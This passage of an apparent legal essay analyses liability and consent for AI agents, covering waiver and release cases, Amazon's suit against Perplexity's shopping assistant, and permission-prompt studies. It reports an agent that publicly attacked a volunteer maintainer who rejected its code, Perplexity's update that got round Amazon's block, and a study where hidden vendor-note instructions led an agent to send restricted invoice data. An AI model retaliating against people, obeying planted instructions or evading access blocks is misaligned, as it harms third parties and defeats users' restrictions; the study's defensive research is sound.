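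The defence did succeed in *Imperial Chemical Industries Ltd v Shatwell* (1964). George and James Shatwell set off explosives at a quarry. The regulations required them to test detonators from a shelter, and their employer, ICI, had explained the danger, repeated the rule and punished a man who broke it. While a colleague was fetching wires that would let them test from a safe distance, George suggested not waiting the few minutes for him, and James agreed. The detonator exploded and injured both men. George sued ICI, arguing that as James's employer it was liable for his negligence. The lower courts awarded George half his damages, but the House of Lords awarded nothing, because he had truly accepted the risk and ICI itself was not at fault.

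A provider would come closest to ICI's position if a user had received a specific warning, switched off every check anyway, and then run the agent on her only copy of something. Even then, the provider would have to show that its own software wasn't to blame.

By 1964, the defence mattered much less than it had in Lamson's time because American states had introduced workers' compensation. These schemes pay an injured employee fixed benefits whether or not anyone was careless. In return, the employee generally can't sue the employer, so it no longer matters whether he accepted the danger. Users of AI agents have no similar scheme.

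Comparative fault, which British lawyers call contributory negligence, also reduced the role of the assumption-of-risk defence outside the workplace. A court can now lower the damages awarded to someone who was careless about her own safety, instead of choosing between full compensation and none. Oregon has gone further and abolished implied assumption of risk by statute, except for the inherent dangers of skiing.

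### Three prompts for the same deletion

Suppose the designer's agent finds a folder of old drafts and proposes to delete it. Forty of the files exist nowhere else, and redoing them would cost her €4,000.

A prompt that stated the loss plainly might read "Delete this folder permanently? 40 files have no other copy." A designer who reads this and clicks "Allow" knows the danger and permits the deletion. If the agent then deletes only that folder, the loss is hers. The provider has done nothing wrong, so it hardly needs a defence. But her click doesn't excuse the provider if the agent also erases a neighbouring folder. The provider could try to cover this by adding to the prompt that she accepts losses caused by its own mistakes. That addition would be a release, and a judge would have to decide whether to enforce it.

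Now suppose the card reads only "Free up 2 GB by removing duplicates?" and the list of files is behind a small "Details" link. The agent has carelessly counted the forty files as duplicates. She has permitted the removal of duplicates and doesn't know that any other files are at risk. The provider's best argument comes from Lord Watson, who accepted that a worker might take on a danger if he "had the means of appreciating" it. The link arguably gave her the means. However, she had read on the card that the files were duplicates, so she had little reason to open the link.

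Old warehouse cases also support her. *Contracts of Adhesion Under California Law* (1967) explains that a storage company could limit its liability for a customer's goods only if it clearly pointed out the limit. Small print in the body of the contract wasn't enough. But in a 1921 case, a company that warned a customer about a coming strike escaped liability when he delivered his goods anyway, even for losses unrelated to the strike. Applying that ruling to permission prompts would go too far, because a warning about one danger is a poor reason to make someone bear all the others. The California Supreme Court later attributed the result to the case's special business setting.

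The third prompt has the same plain wording as the first, but it is the fiftieth she has seen that day. Lord Pearce, a judge in the Shatwell case, said the defence doesn't apply to consent obtained by pressure, "whether social, economic, or simply habit". He was discussing employees, and a provider could reply that the designer worked for herself and could have taken a break. But the provider decides how often its software shows prompts and how similar they look.

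Payne argued that the main question should be whether the defendant *reasonably believed* that the other person accepted the risk, not what that person actually thought. This test can help defendants. A New York court let an ice-hockey rink assume that spectators understood and accepted the danger of a flying puck, without asking each of them whether they had seen a game before. A provider could similarly assume that users know agents make mistakes. But it would be harder for the provider to justify believing that a user accepted the risk with their fiftieth approval click if, like Anthropic, it had measured how rarely people refuse dangerous commands by that point.

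The user's late click still gives the agent permission to make the deletion. If the prompt was accurate, she would have to claim that the provider was careless to rely on a warning it knew people would stop reading. She might lose, because she could have read the warning. But the click is weak evidence that she agreed to excuse the provider's carelessness.

### The release at the hospital

Sign-up terms can include an express release, which avoids these arguments about what a click implied. The leading American case on when such a release is void arose from Hugo Tunkl's admission to the University of California's hospital in Los Angeles in June 1956. The admission conditions he signed released the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence if it had chosen them carefully. He later sued over his treatment by two doctors, and his widow continued the case after he died.

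Tunkl had been in great pain and under sedation when he signed, and he probably couldn't read the form. A jury nevertheless found that he knew or should have known what the release meant. The California Supreme Court therefore had to treat it as a release he understood, and it still refused to enforce it. Tobriner (1963), in *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California*, identified six features of transactions in which such releases are invalid:

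1. The business is of a type that people generally think suitable for public regulation.
2. It provides a service of great public importance, which is often a practical necessity for some people.
3. It offers the service to anyone who wants it, or to anyone who meets set standards.
4. Because people need the service, the business has a decisive bargaining advantage.
5. It uses a standard form and gives customers no chance to pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence.
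6. The customer's person or property comes under its control, and so is exposed to its carelessness.

A transaction needs only some of these features, but the hospital's had all six. A patient could not reject the form, negotiate over it or go to another hospital. As Tobriner put it, the admission room of a hospital "contains no bargaining table". Someone in that position doesn't really agree to take over the risk, and he may not get anything adequate in return. The court did not object to private deals in which one side freely accepts a risk for a price.

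The hospital warned that claims would use up money meant for medical research. The court answered that patients would still have to prove negligence, so the hospital would not be insuring their recovery. The same answer applies to a provider that argues it would have to pay for everything that goes wrong without a release.

### Waivers for skiing

Many courts will enforce a liability release for a sport such as skiing when they would reject one for a hospital, because hardly anyone needs to ski. Yen writes in *Bagley v Mount Bachelor, Inc* that these releases are so common that almost every adult has signed one.

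In the case that Yen discusses, both sides had good arguments. Bagley, an expert snowboarder, bought a season pass to the Mt. Bachelor ski area in Oregon in September 2005. He signed a release covering every claim except those for intentional misconduct. The pass and a sign at each lift terminal repeated the release, and he rode the lifts at least 119 times. In February 2006, an accident on a jump the resort had built left him permanently paralysed. He claimed the resort had been negligent in designing, building, maintaining and inspecting the jump.

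In 2013, Oregon's Court of Appeals enforced the release against Bagley. The court could hardly imagine clearer wording, and the claim was only for ordinary negligence. It also reasoned that snowboarding wasn't an essential service, so Bagley could have refused terms he disliked.

The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision. In *Bagley v. Mt. Bachelor, Inc*, Brewer (2014) agreed that the wording was clear and counted this in the resort's favour. But Bagley couldn't negotiate or pay extra for protection, and the few ski areas in Oregon generally used similar releases. Only the resort could inspect and correct a jump it had built, or spread the cost of accidents among its customers. The court thought the public could have an interest in a service's safety even if the service wasn't essential. Vermont's highest court had reasoned similarly in 1995, after a skier hit a metal pole beside a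 lift queue. It added that broad waivers would remove an important incentive for resorts to manage risks.

Oregon's legislature has since sided with the operators. A law that took effect in April 2026 lets recreation businesses rely on releases for ordinary negligence, according to LegiPlex's *Oregon Senate Bill SB1517* (2026). Every other western state already recognized such releases, according to the preamble to a related bill, Oregon Legislative Assembly's *A-Eng. SB 1593*. Pascone's *SB 1517 B Staff Measure Summary* (2026) lists the new law's conditions: the participant must sign voluntarily, and the release must be clear and disclose the risks. The release covers only injuries that result from those risks. Participants can still bring some claims, such as those over badly maintained safety gear or staff whose safety training was negligent. The original bill applied only to ski areas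 and would also have required them to let participants opt out of the release for a fee, according to Pascone's *SB 1517 Staff Measure Summary* (2026). That option would have addressed Tobriner's fifth feature, but the final version doesn't require it.

The law covers sport, fitness and recreation, along with volunteers who maintain the facilities. It doesn't cover software, so the reasoning in Bagley's case should still guide Oregon judges when they consider a release in an AI agent's terms. A sentence that makes the user "responsible for all Actions" discloses no particular risk, so it would fit the legislature's conditions poorly, even though the law was written to help businesses.

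Oregon's skiing statute makes skiers accept "inherent risks" such as weather, rocks and steep terrain, but the state's courts don't extend this to unreasonable dangers that the resort creates. Although a provider might argue that mistakes are as much a part of using a language model as ice is of skiing, an agent's software resembles the resort's jump more than the weather.

### An optional agent and an unavoidable one

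The table applies the six features from Tunkl's case to two agents whose terms release the provider from liability for negligence. One is a shopping agent that compares prices and buys household goods. The other works for a health clinic that has closed its phone line and front desk, so patients can book appointments and renew prescriptions only through the agent.

| Feature | Shopping agent | Clinic's agent |
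|---|---|---|
| Suitable for public regulation | Partly, since consumer and payment laws apply | Yes |
| Important or necessary service | No, users can shop for themselves | Yes |
| Open to the public | Yes | Yes, to anyone the clinic accepts |
| Bargaining advantage because people need it | Weak | Strong |
| Standard form, no paid protection | Probably | Probably |
| User's person or property under its control | Yes, if it can spend her money | Yes, it handles her prescriptions |

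A California judge would probably enforce the shopping agent's release for ordinary mistakes, such as buying the wrong kettle, because the most important feature, need, is missing, though three others are present. The release would be weaker if the agent paid for something after the user had told it to cancel. In *Hiroshima v. Bank of Italy* (1926), which Tobriner cites, a California court refused to let a bank disclaim liability for ignoring a customer's order to stop a payment. The provider could answer that it isn't a bank and the public doesn't depend on it in the same way.

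The clinic's release should fail because its patients are in much the same position as Tunkl, except that they see the form on a phone instead of in an admission room. The company that supplies the agent shouldn't gain much by arguing that only the clinic provides medical care, because patients can't reach that care without the agent, and a lost prescription can harm them whichever company lost it.

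An agent could move from one column to the other without any change in its software. If enough shops accepted orders only from agents, users who were once free to do without one would no longer have a practical alternative.

Brewer's approach would cast some doubt even on the shopping agent's release, because it gives less weight to need and more to who can prevent the harm. The provider designs and tests the software, and can spread losses among its users. A user with many shopping agents to choose from would still have a weaker case than Bagley, unless all the agents came with the same release.

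### A careless approval and a smaller claim

A user can be careless without agreeing to bear the loss. Under comparative fault, her carelessness reduces her compensation. If *L* is her loss and *s* is her share of the responsibility, she receives *L* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose the agent carelessly described the €4,000 of drafts as duplicates, and the designer didn't read the folder's name, "Only copies – keep", which the card also showed. A judge might put 30% of the responsibility on her and 70% on the provider, so she would receive €2,800. If this was her fiftieth prompt that day, the judge might lower her share of the responsibility to 15%, and she would receive €3,400. If the name appeared only behind the "Details" link, her share might be zero, and she would receive the full €4,000. If she had accepted the risk in the way George Shatwell did, or signed an enforceable release, she would receive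 nothing.

These percentages are only illustrations, because judges have no formula for them. Under the British statute of 1945, courts reduce damages to the extent they think "just and equitable", given the claimant's share in the responsibility. Atiyah mentions that they may consider how careless each side was and whether one was in a position of authority. For a permission prompt, a judge could consider how clear the card was, how many had come before it, whether the user could read the command and whether the provider could have made the deletion reversible.

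Even a seriously careless claimant can still recover some damages. In *Stapley v. Gypsum Mines* (1953), two miners failed to bring down a dangerous roof and went back to their ordinary work against orders. The roof fell and killed one of them. His widow still recovered 20% of her damages from the employer, because the other miner was partly to blame. For the designer, 20% of the loss would be €800. In many American states, however, a claimant who is more than half at fault recovers nothing.

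She may also have trouble bringing a negligence claim, because courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses. She would then have to sue for breach of contract, where many courts don't divide losses this way. A careless approval might count as a failure to avoid the loss, or it might not count at all.

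## Harm to other people and access to other people's systems

The designer can give up her own claim for €4,000 of lost drafts because the drafts were hers. But suppose her agent asks to send one client's unreleased logo to another client as a sample of her work, and she clicks "Allow". She had promised the first client confidentiality. Her approval does not change his rights, because only he can release her from that promise.

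Approving the action worsens the user's own legal position, because someone who orders a wrongful act is generally liable for it as if she had done it herself. If a homeowner tells a gardener to cut down a tree that turns out to be her neighbour's, the neighbour can sue her for ordering it and the gardener for doing it, even if the gardener believed the tree was hers. The gardener may then be able to recover his loss from her. A provider can arrange a similar right in its terms by having users promise that their instructions break no laws. That promise affects only how the provider and the user share the cost. It doesn't reduce the client's rights, because the client never agreed to it.

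The client can still give the agent permission through her. If he had told her she could show the logo to anyone she liked, she could have the agent send it. Websites raise a harder problem, because a website's operator may allow a customer to use the site but object to software using it for her.

### A shopping assistant on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and return instructions. The browser on her own computer carries these out, so only her computer communicates with Amazon.

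Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't allow this. According to Amazon's complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. Perplexity also declined to label the assistant's visits with a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies the visiting software to a website. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into the store, and Amazon sued in November. Perplexity had called Amazon's threats "bullying", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025).

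Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. It also lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. The customers had given the assistant access to their accounts, but Amazon argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission too.

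The Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* supported Amazon. Power ran a website that brought together people's accounts on different social networks. With its users' permission, it sent promotional invitations to their Facebook friends. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched addresses and carried on. The court held that Power needed authorization both from its users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. It compared Power to someone who has a friend's permission and key to borrow jewellery from the friend's safe deposit box. The bank can still turn him away if he arrives carrying a shotgun.

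Judge Maxine Chesney applied this rule on 9 March 2026. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both statutes by continuing after Amazon told it to stop, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, that barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

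### The user as the person who enters

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction because Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organization, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, "however advanced". Accessing a computer means entering it, and Perplexity's servers didn't communicate directly with Amazon's computers, so the customer entered them with the assistant's help. The California claim probably failed for the same reason.

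The court distinguished Power's case partly because the judges there had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on whether that access was authorized. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, customers might be criminally liable for helping Perplexity break in. Amazon also failed to show that it needed urgent protection. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and considered the risk that the assistant might miss the best price or product to be weak evidence of harm.

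Because the court treated the customer as the one accessing Amazon's systems, it didn't have to consider whether Perplexity was authorized, and it never decided whether a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal.

Much therefore depends on which computer contacts the website. The table compares Comet with two earlier products and with an agent that runs on its provider's computers.

| Software | What it did | What contacted the website | Did the company "access" it? |
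|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Sent invitations through Facebook | Power's own systems | Yes, the court assumed |
| BrandTotal, a browser extension | Passively collected data Facebook's owner had already sent to the user | The user's browser | No |
| Comet's assistant | Browsed and bought goods on request | The user's browser | Probably not |
| An agent on its provider's computers | Browses and buys goods on request | The provider's computers | Undecided |

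The last row covers many agents. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent in 2025, it said the agent worked on its own virtual computer. A customer could give both kinds of agent the same instruction and see the same result, yet only one provider might be breaking a federal criminal law. The Ninth Circuit also left open whether a provider with more control over its agent could count as entering a website. Ropes & Gray expects the analysis to change as agents act with less direction from users.

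The court warned that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still restrict access through its customer terms of service.

That footnote could matter a great deal to users, because if the customer is the one who enters, she is also the one who breaks Amazon's rules. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them. A criminal case against an ordinary shopper seems very unlikely given what the court said about lenity, but Amazon could more easily close her account.

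Contract claims against companies can be expensive. LinkedIn had a dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles, and a court ruled that collecting the data probably didn't violate the CFAA. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

### Amazon's next moves

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

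Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon alleges that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. This dispute could reopen the case, because the August ruling depended on what those servers did and was only a prediction based on the evidence so far.

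That weekend, Amazon had also blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon was citing the customer's acceptance of terms she probably never read against the permission she had just given her agent. That permission is better evidence of what she wants, but the terms can still bind her.

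### Whose permission should prevail

In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) proposes asking whose purposes an agent is serving rather than where its software is located, which Wu considers a poor test. If a user may enter a website, courts should presume that a provider whose agent follows her instructions may enter as well. The website could rebut this presumption by showing that a particular visit served the provider's own purposes. On the present evidence, the presumption would protect Comet, because Perplexity sent the screenshots to its servers to do what the customer had asked, but it would not protect a provider that used her login to build its own price database.

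Wu's best support is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search, although his department's policy forbade it. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because a person either can or cannot enter a part of a system, and a bad purpose doesn't change this. Wu argues that Amazon's objection is similar, since it concerns the customer's choice of software and doesn't affect her right to enter. The Ninth Circuit had also ruled in 2018 that a support company called Rimini didn't violate California's statute when it used automated tools to download files for Oracle's customers. Oracle's terms prohibited that method, but the customers were entitled to the files.

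The argument is weaker where Perplexity worked around Amazon's technical barrier. Wu calls that barrier a contract term "dressed in code", because the customer's password still worked. But the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* expressly left open whether such limits count as closed gates. A customer's password also doesn't seem to authorize an agent that Amazon has refused, just as a gym member's card doesn't authorize her to bring in a drone that the gym has refused.

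The errand test is also hard to apply when an agent serves both the user and the provider, as when it buys what the user wanted from a seller that pays the provider a commission. The website's operator can see the agent's requests but not the instruction behind them, so it may have to sue to find out whose errand the agent was running. Wu accepts this difficulty and would leave the remaining questions to the exchange of evidence before trial.

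Websites have real interests to protect, especially security. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment details, which are kept in secure storage. Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which the company thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. An agent that doesn't identify itself also makes it harder for a shop to tell a customer from a thief with a stolen password. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship. Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalized pages is more about that relationship than about safety. Goldman argues that website owners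 in general need to be able to keep out attackers but will claim more power than that requires.

The economic argument is about whether users should have the right to send software wherever they may go themselves, or websites should have the right to refuse it. Ronald Coase's work on property rights suggests that this choice matters much less when bargaining is cheap. Suppose an agent saves a customer €3 worth of time on an order and costs the shop €1 in lost advertising. A shop with the right to refuse could let the agent in for a fee of between €1 and €3, and a shop without that right would have to let it in free. The agent does the shopping either way, and the right only affects how the benefit is divided. If agents instead cost the shop €5 an order in fraud and returns, both sides would be better off agreeing to keep them out.

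Bargaining is often expensive, though, which favours the user. A new provider would have to negotiate with thousands of websites before its agent became useful, and an individual user can't negotiate at all. A shop may also reject almost any offer to admit a rival's agent, to protect its own. Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which makes purchases on other retailers' websites. But a shop that must admit every agent may raise its prices to replace lost advertising revenue, and customers who do their own shopping would pay those prices too.

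In August the Ninth Circuit took the user's side of this argument, at least for now. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Civil liberties groups had also supported Perplexity, in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined.

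I find the case against using hacking law here persuasive, because a shopper's choice of software is a bad reason to treat anyone as a criminal. That doesn't mean websites must admit every agent. A sensible compromise would let users send agents that identify themselves and let websites exclude those that cause a specific harm. But once an agent identifies itself, a website can easily block it for any reason, which gives providers a motive to hide what their agents are. The compromise would work only if some other rule, perhaps in competition law, limited the reasons for blocking. Some companies are avoiding the conflict by agreement. Shopify lets agents check out through its own system, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have published a standard for selling through agents.

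### An agent that attacked a volunteer

Amazon can at least block an agent it doesn't want. In February 2026, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the submission, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. The person who had set up the agent and left it running later said anonymously that they hadn't told it to write the post and hadn't read the post before it appeared.

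The operator had given the agent broad permission to contribute to software projects and to write a blog. Under the rules on an agent's authority, that permission would probably cover a post complaining that a project had rejected the agent's code, but it is much harder to read it as covering an attack on a stranger's character. A sensible assistant with the same instructions would have known that such an attack could hurt the stranger and embarrass the operator, and would have asked first.

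For Shambaugh, however, the limits of the permission matter only for deciding who is accountable to him. Even an express instruction to attack him couldn't have made the post acceptable, because the operator had no power to waive Shambaugh's interest in his own reputation.

If the agent is just an instrument, as DeMott argues, the operator published the post, much like someone who uses a machine to send a letter. But to win a defamation case in the United States, a private person must usually prove that the post made a false statement of fact and that the publisher was at least careless about whether it was true. A public figure must prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An operator who never read the post can hardly have known it was false, and calling a person a "gatekeeper" is probably an opinion. The operator could therefore be to blame for the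 post without owing damages.

The operator was more clearly careless in setting up the agent. They gave it standing permission to publish and reviewed nothing. Anyone who lets an agent deal with strangers unsupervised should expect some of them to say no, and a rule to hold back any post about a named person would have been easy to add. I would therefore put most of the responsibility on the operator. The model's developer might deserve a share if it knew that its model tended to retaliate and did nothing about it. The website that hosted the blog would be hard to hold liable, because American law generally protects hosts from liability for what others post.

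Classifying the attack as autonomous drift, in Yao's terms, would shift more of the responsibility to the developer. That seems too generous to an operator who chose not to look and whose permission was too vague either to cover the attack or to prevent it.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents users and developers from arguing in their defence that the agent acted on its own.

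Under the statute, a plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim, such as carelessness and damage. The defendant may present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how far others were at fault, and may raise any other defence the law allows.

In a case like Shambaugh's, a California court would therefore have to reject the defense that the agent decided to write the post. The operator could still argue that the post was true or only expressed an opinion, that somebody had hijacked the agent, or that a reasonable person couldn't have foreseen the attack. The last argument is close to the one the statute forbids, because an agent's independence is a large part of what makes it hard to predict. Judges will probably have to separate the two by asking what precautions the defendant took. A defendant who tested the agent and limited what it could publish, but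 was still surprised by the attack, could credibly argue that it was unforeseeable, while one who took no precautions would in effect be blaming the agent's autonomy.

The rule on other people's fault also determines how much a user's approval protects a provider. Suppose the designer's client sues both her and the provider over the leaked logo. The provider can't argue that its agent acted alone, but it can show that the designer clicked "Allow" on an accurate card, and a court might place most or all of the fault on her. The provider can't use her click to reduce the client's total compensation, because the client approved nothing and wasn't careless.

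### The people in the user's inbox

A user exposes other people's information as soon as she connects her email to an agent, even if the agent never sends a message. The designer's inbox holds her clients' addresses, their complaints about their bosses and perhaps a note from one of them about an illness. Nobody asked the clients whether the agent's provider could process what they wrote to her.

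Under the GDPR, her consent covers her own data, not theirs. She can't rely on the exemption for purely personal or household activities because she runs a business. Even if she were a private user, the exemption wouldn't cover the company that supplies the agent.

Consent is only one lawful basis for using personal data, however, and it would be unreasonable to require an assistant to get permission from everyone who has emailed its user. A company can instead rely on a "legitimate interest" if the processing is necessary for that interest and the other person's rights don't outweigh it. Reading a client's email to find a meeting date would probably qualify, because people who write to a business expect somebody there to handle their messages. Using the same email to train a model or build a profile of the client is much harder to justify.

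European data protection regulators made a similar distinction in 2020 for apps that read people's bank accounts. Such an app can also access the names of everyone who has paid its user or received money from her, which the regulators called "silent party data". They accepted that an app could process this data to provide the service the user had asked for, but generally not for the company's other purposes. The comparison is useful, although an inbox reveals far more about other people than a bank statement does.

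The client's note about an illness is the hardest case. The GDPR gives health data special protection, and a legitimate interest isn't enough to justify processing it. The provider would need the client's explicit consent or one of a few exceptions, none of which obviously fits an assistant sorting somebody else's mail. An agent has to read an email to find out whether it mentions an illness. A strict interpretation would therefore make almost any email agent unlawful, while a lenient one would leave the client with very little protection.

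California's wiretapping law raises the same problem because it generally requires the consent of everyone in a private conversation. Wu describes a 2021 case, *Graham v. Noom*, in which a federal court treated a company that recorded a website's communications as an extension of that website, because it didn't use the recordings for itself. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), another judge adopted a stricter test, based on whether the company is *capable* of using the data for its own purposes. An agent that only sorts the designer's mail would probably count as part of her business under the 2021 approach, but under the stricter test its provider could be an eavesdropper if it could train models on her clients' messages, even if it never did. The law mainly covers messages in transit, though, so it may not apply to old emails in her inbox.

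The designer can reduce the problem by connecting only the folder the agent needs, or by choosing a provider that promises not to train on her mail. Her clients can't do either, and they probably don't know she uses an agent.

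## Ways of asking that make approval more meaningful

A better prompt could make the designer's own consent more meaningful by showing her what an action would lead to, as well as the command the agent proposes to run. But no prompt shown to her can secure her clients' consent.

### A harmless step that completes a forbidden task

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so someone who checks each part of the request will find nothing wrong. But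 clicking "Allow" sends the auditor the raw rows that the user wanted to withhold.

The researchers call this a cumulative authorization failure. The problem lies in where the file came from, several steps earlier, so a user can read and understand the whole prompt and still not give informed consent. If the agent had instead asked to send the file to a forbidden recipient, an attentive user could have seen the problem in the request itself. A full log of the session would show the file's origin, but the user would have to find the right entry and connect it to the request.

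Their alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows her that connection. It quotes her original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it displays a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. She can open the log entries that support this statement. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so she still has to judge it against her instruction. The facts come from software that records what the agent did, not from the agent's description of its work.

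To test the design, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four interfaces. The ordinary prompt briefly described the action. The second version added exact details, such as the file and recipient, and the third also included the user's original instruction and a full chronological log. The ledger contained the same facts as the third version but organized them around the consequence. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

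| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds |

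Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further drop in unsafe approvals from stating the consequence, from 32.5% to 24.2%, is uncertain because only 20 people used each interface. Their 120 decisions are much weaker evidence than 120 decisions by 120 different people, because one careless volunteer could add six unsafe approvals. After allowing for this, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may help a lot or not at all. The researchers also hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

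People with the ledger took about twice as long as those with the ordinary prompt, but about five seconds less than those with the log. They refused 37 more unsafe requests than people with the ordinary prompt and only seven more harmless ones, so they were mostly telling the two apart better, not just becoming more suspicious.

That tradeoff would look worse in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Replacing the ordinary prompt with the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions, but users would refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend an extra four and a half hours reading. They would probably start reading less carefully long before the thousandth prompt.

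The ledger also did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through several files.

A further weakness is that the volunteers saw only correct statements. In a separate test of 120 requests that broke a restriction, the monitoring software identified 107, missed seven and was inconclusive on six. A user who trusts the ledger might be less careful with those seven than if she had seen no summary.

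The same software can also block actions without asking the user. When the researchers had it block every action it flagged or couldn't verify, one agent's unauthorized actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with hidden instructions. The agent completed 100 harmless tasks, down from 104. If software can recognize that an action breaks the user's own restriction, there is little reason to ask her about it. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the uncertain cases instead, with a note of what evidence is missing.

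### Rules that only postpone the decision

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users set permissions before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

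Participants in one group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a reviewing model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information.

| | Every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
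|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in the end | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than approving every action and 14.5 points less than automated review, but the difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

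Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. Under these rules, 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. No task required private information, so choosing "never" for it would not have blocked any task. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages.

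The first group faced a prompt for every action and refused more often, so choosing "ask" can't be the whole explanation. If the wariest people chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts, the approval rate among the rest would rise. That isn't the whole explanation either, because the 40% in the bottom row already includes everything their "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already taken precautions, but the study can't show this. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the original random assignment, although the result was similar without them.

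Some of these approvals may have been valid consent. "Overreach" in the study means anything outside the original task, and a user can widen the task by saying yes. A traveller who never mentioned insurance might be glad to have it for $12. Other approvals are harder to explain as a wider task. Before the simulation, participants had answered questions about similar actions. They later received prompts for 56 overreaching actions of a type they had said the assistant should never take, and approved 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or found it easier to say yes.

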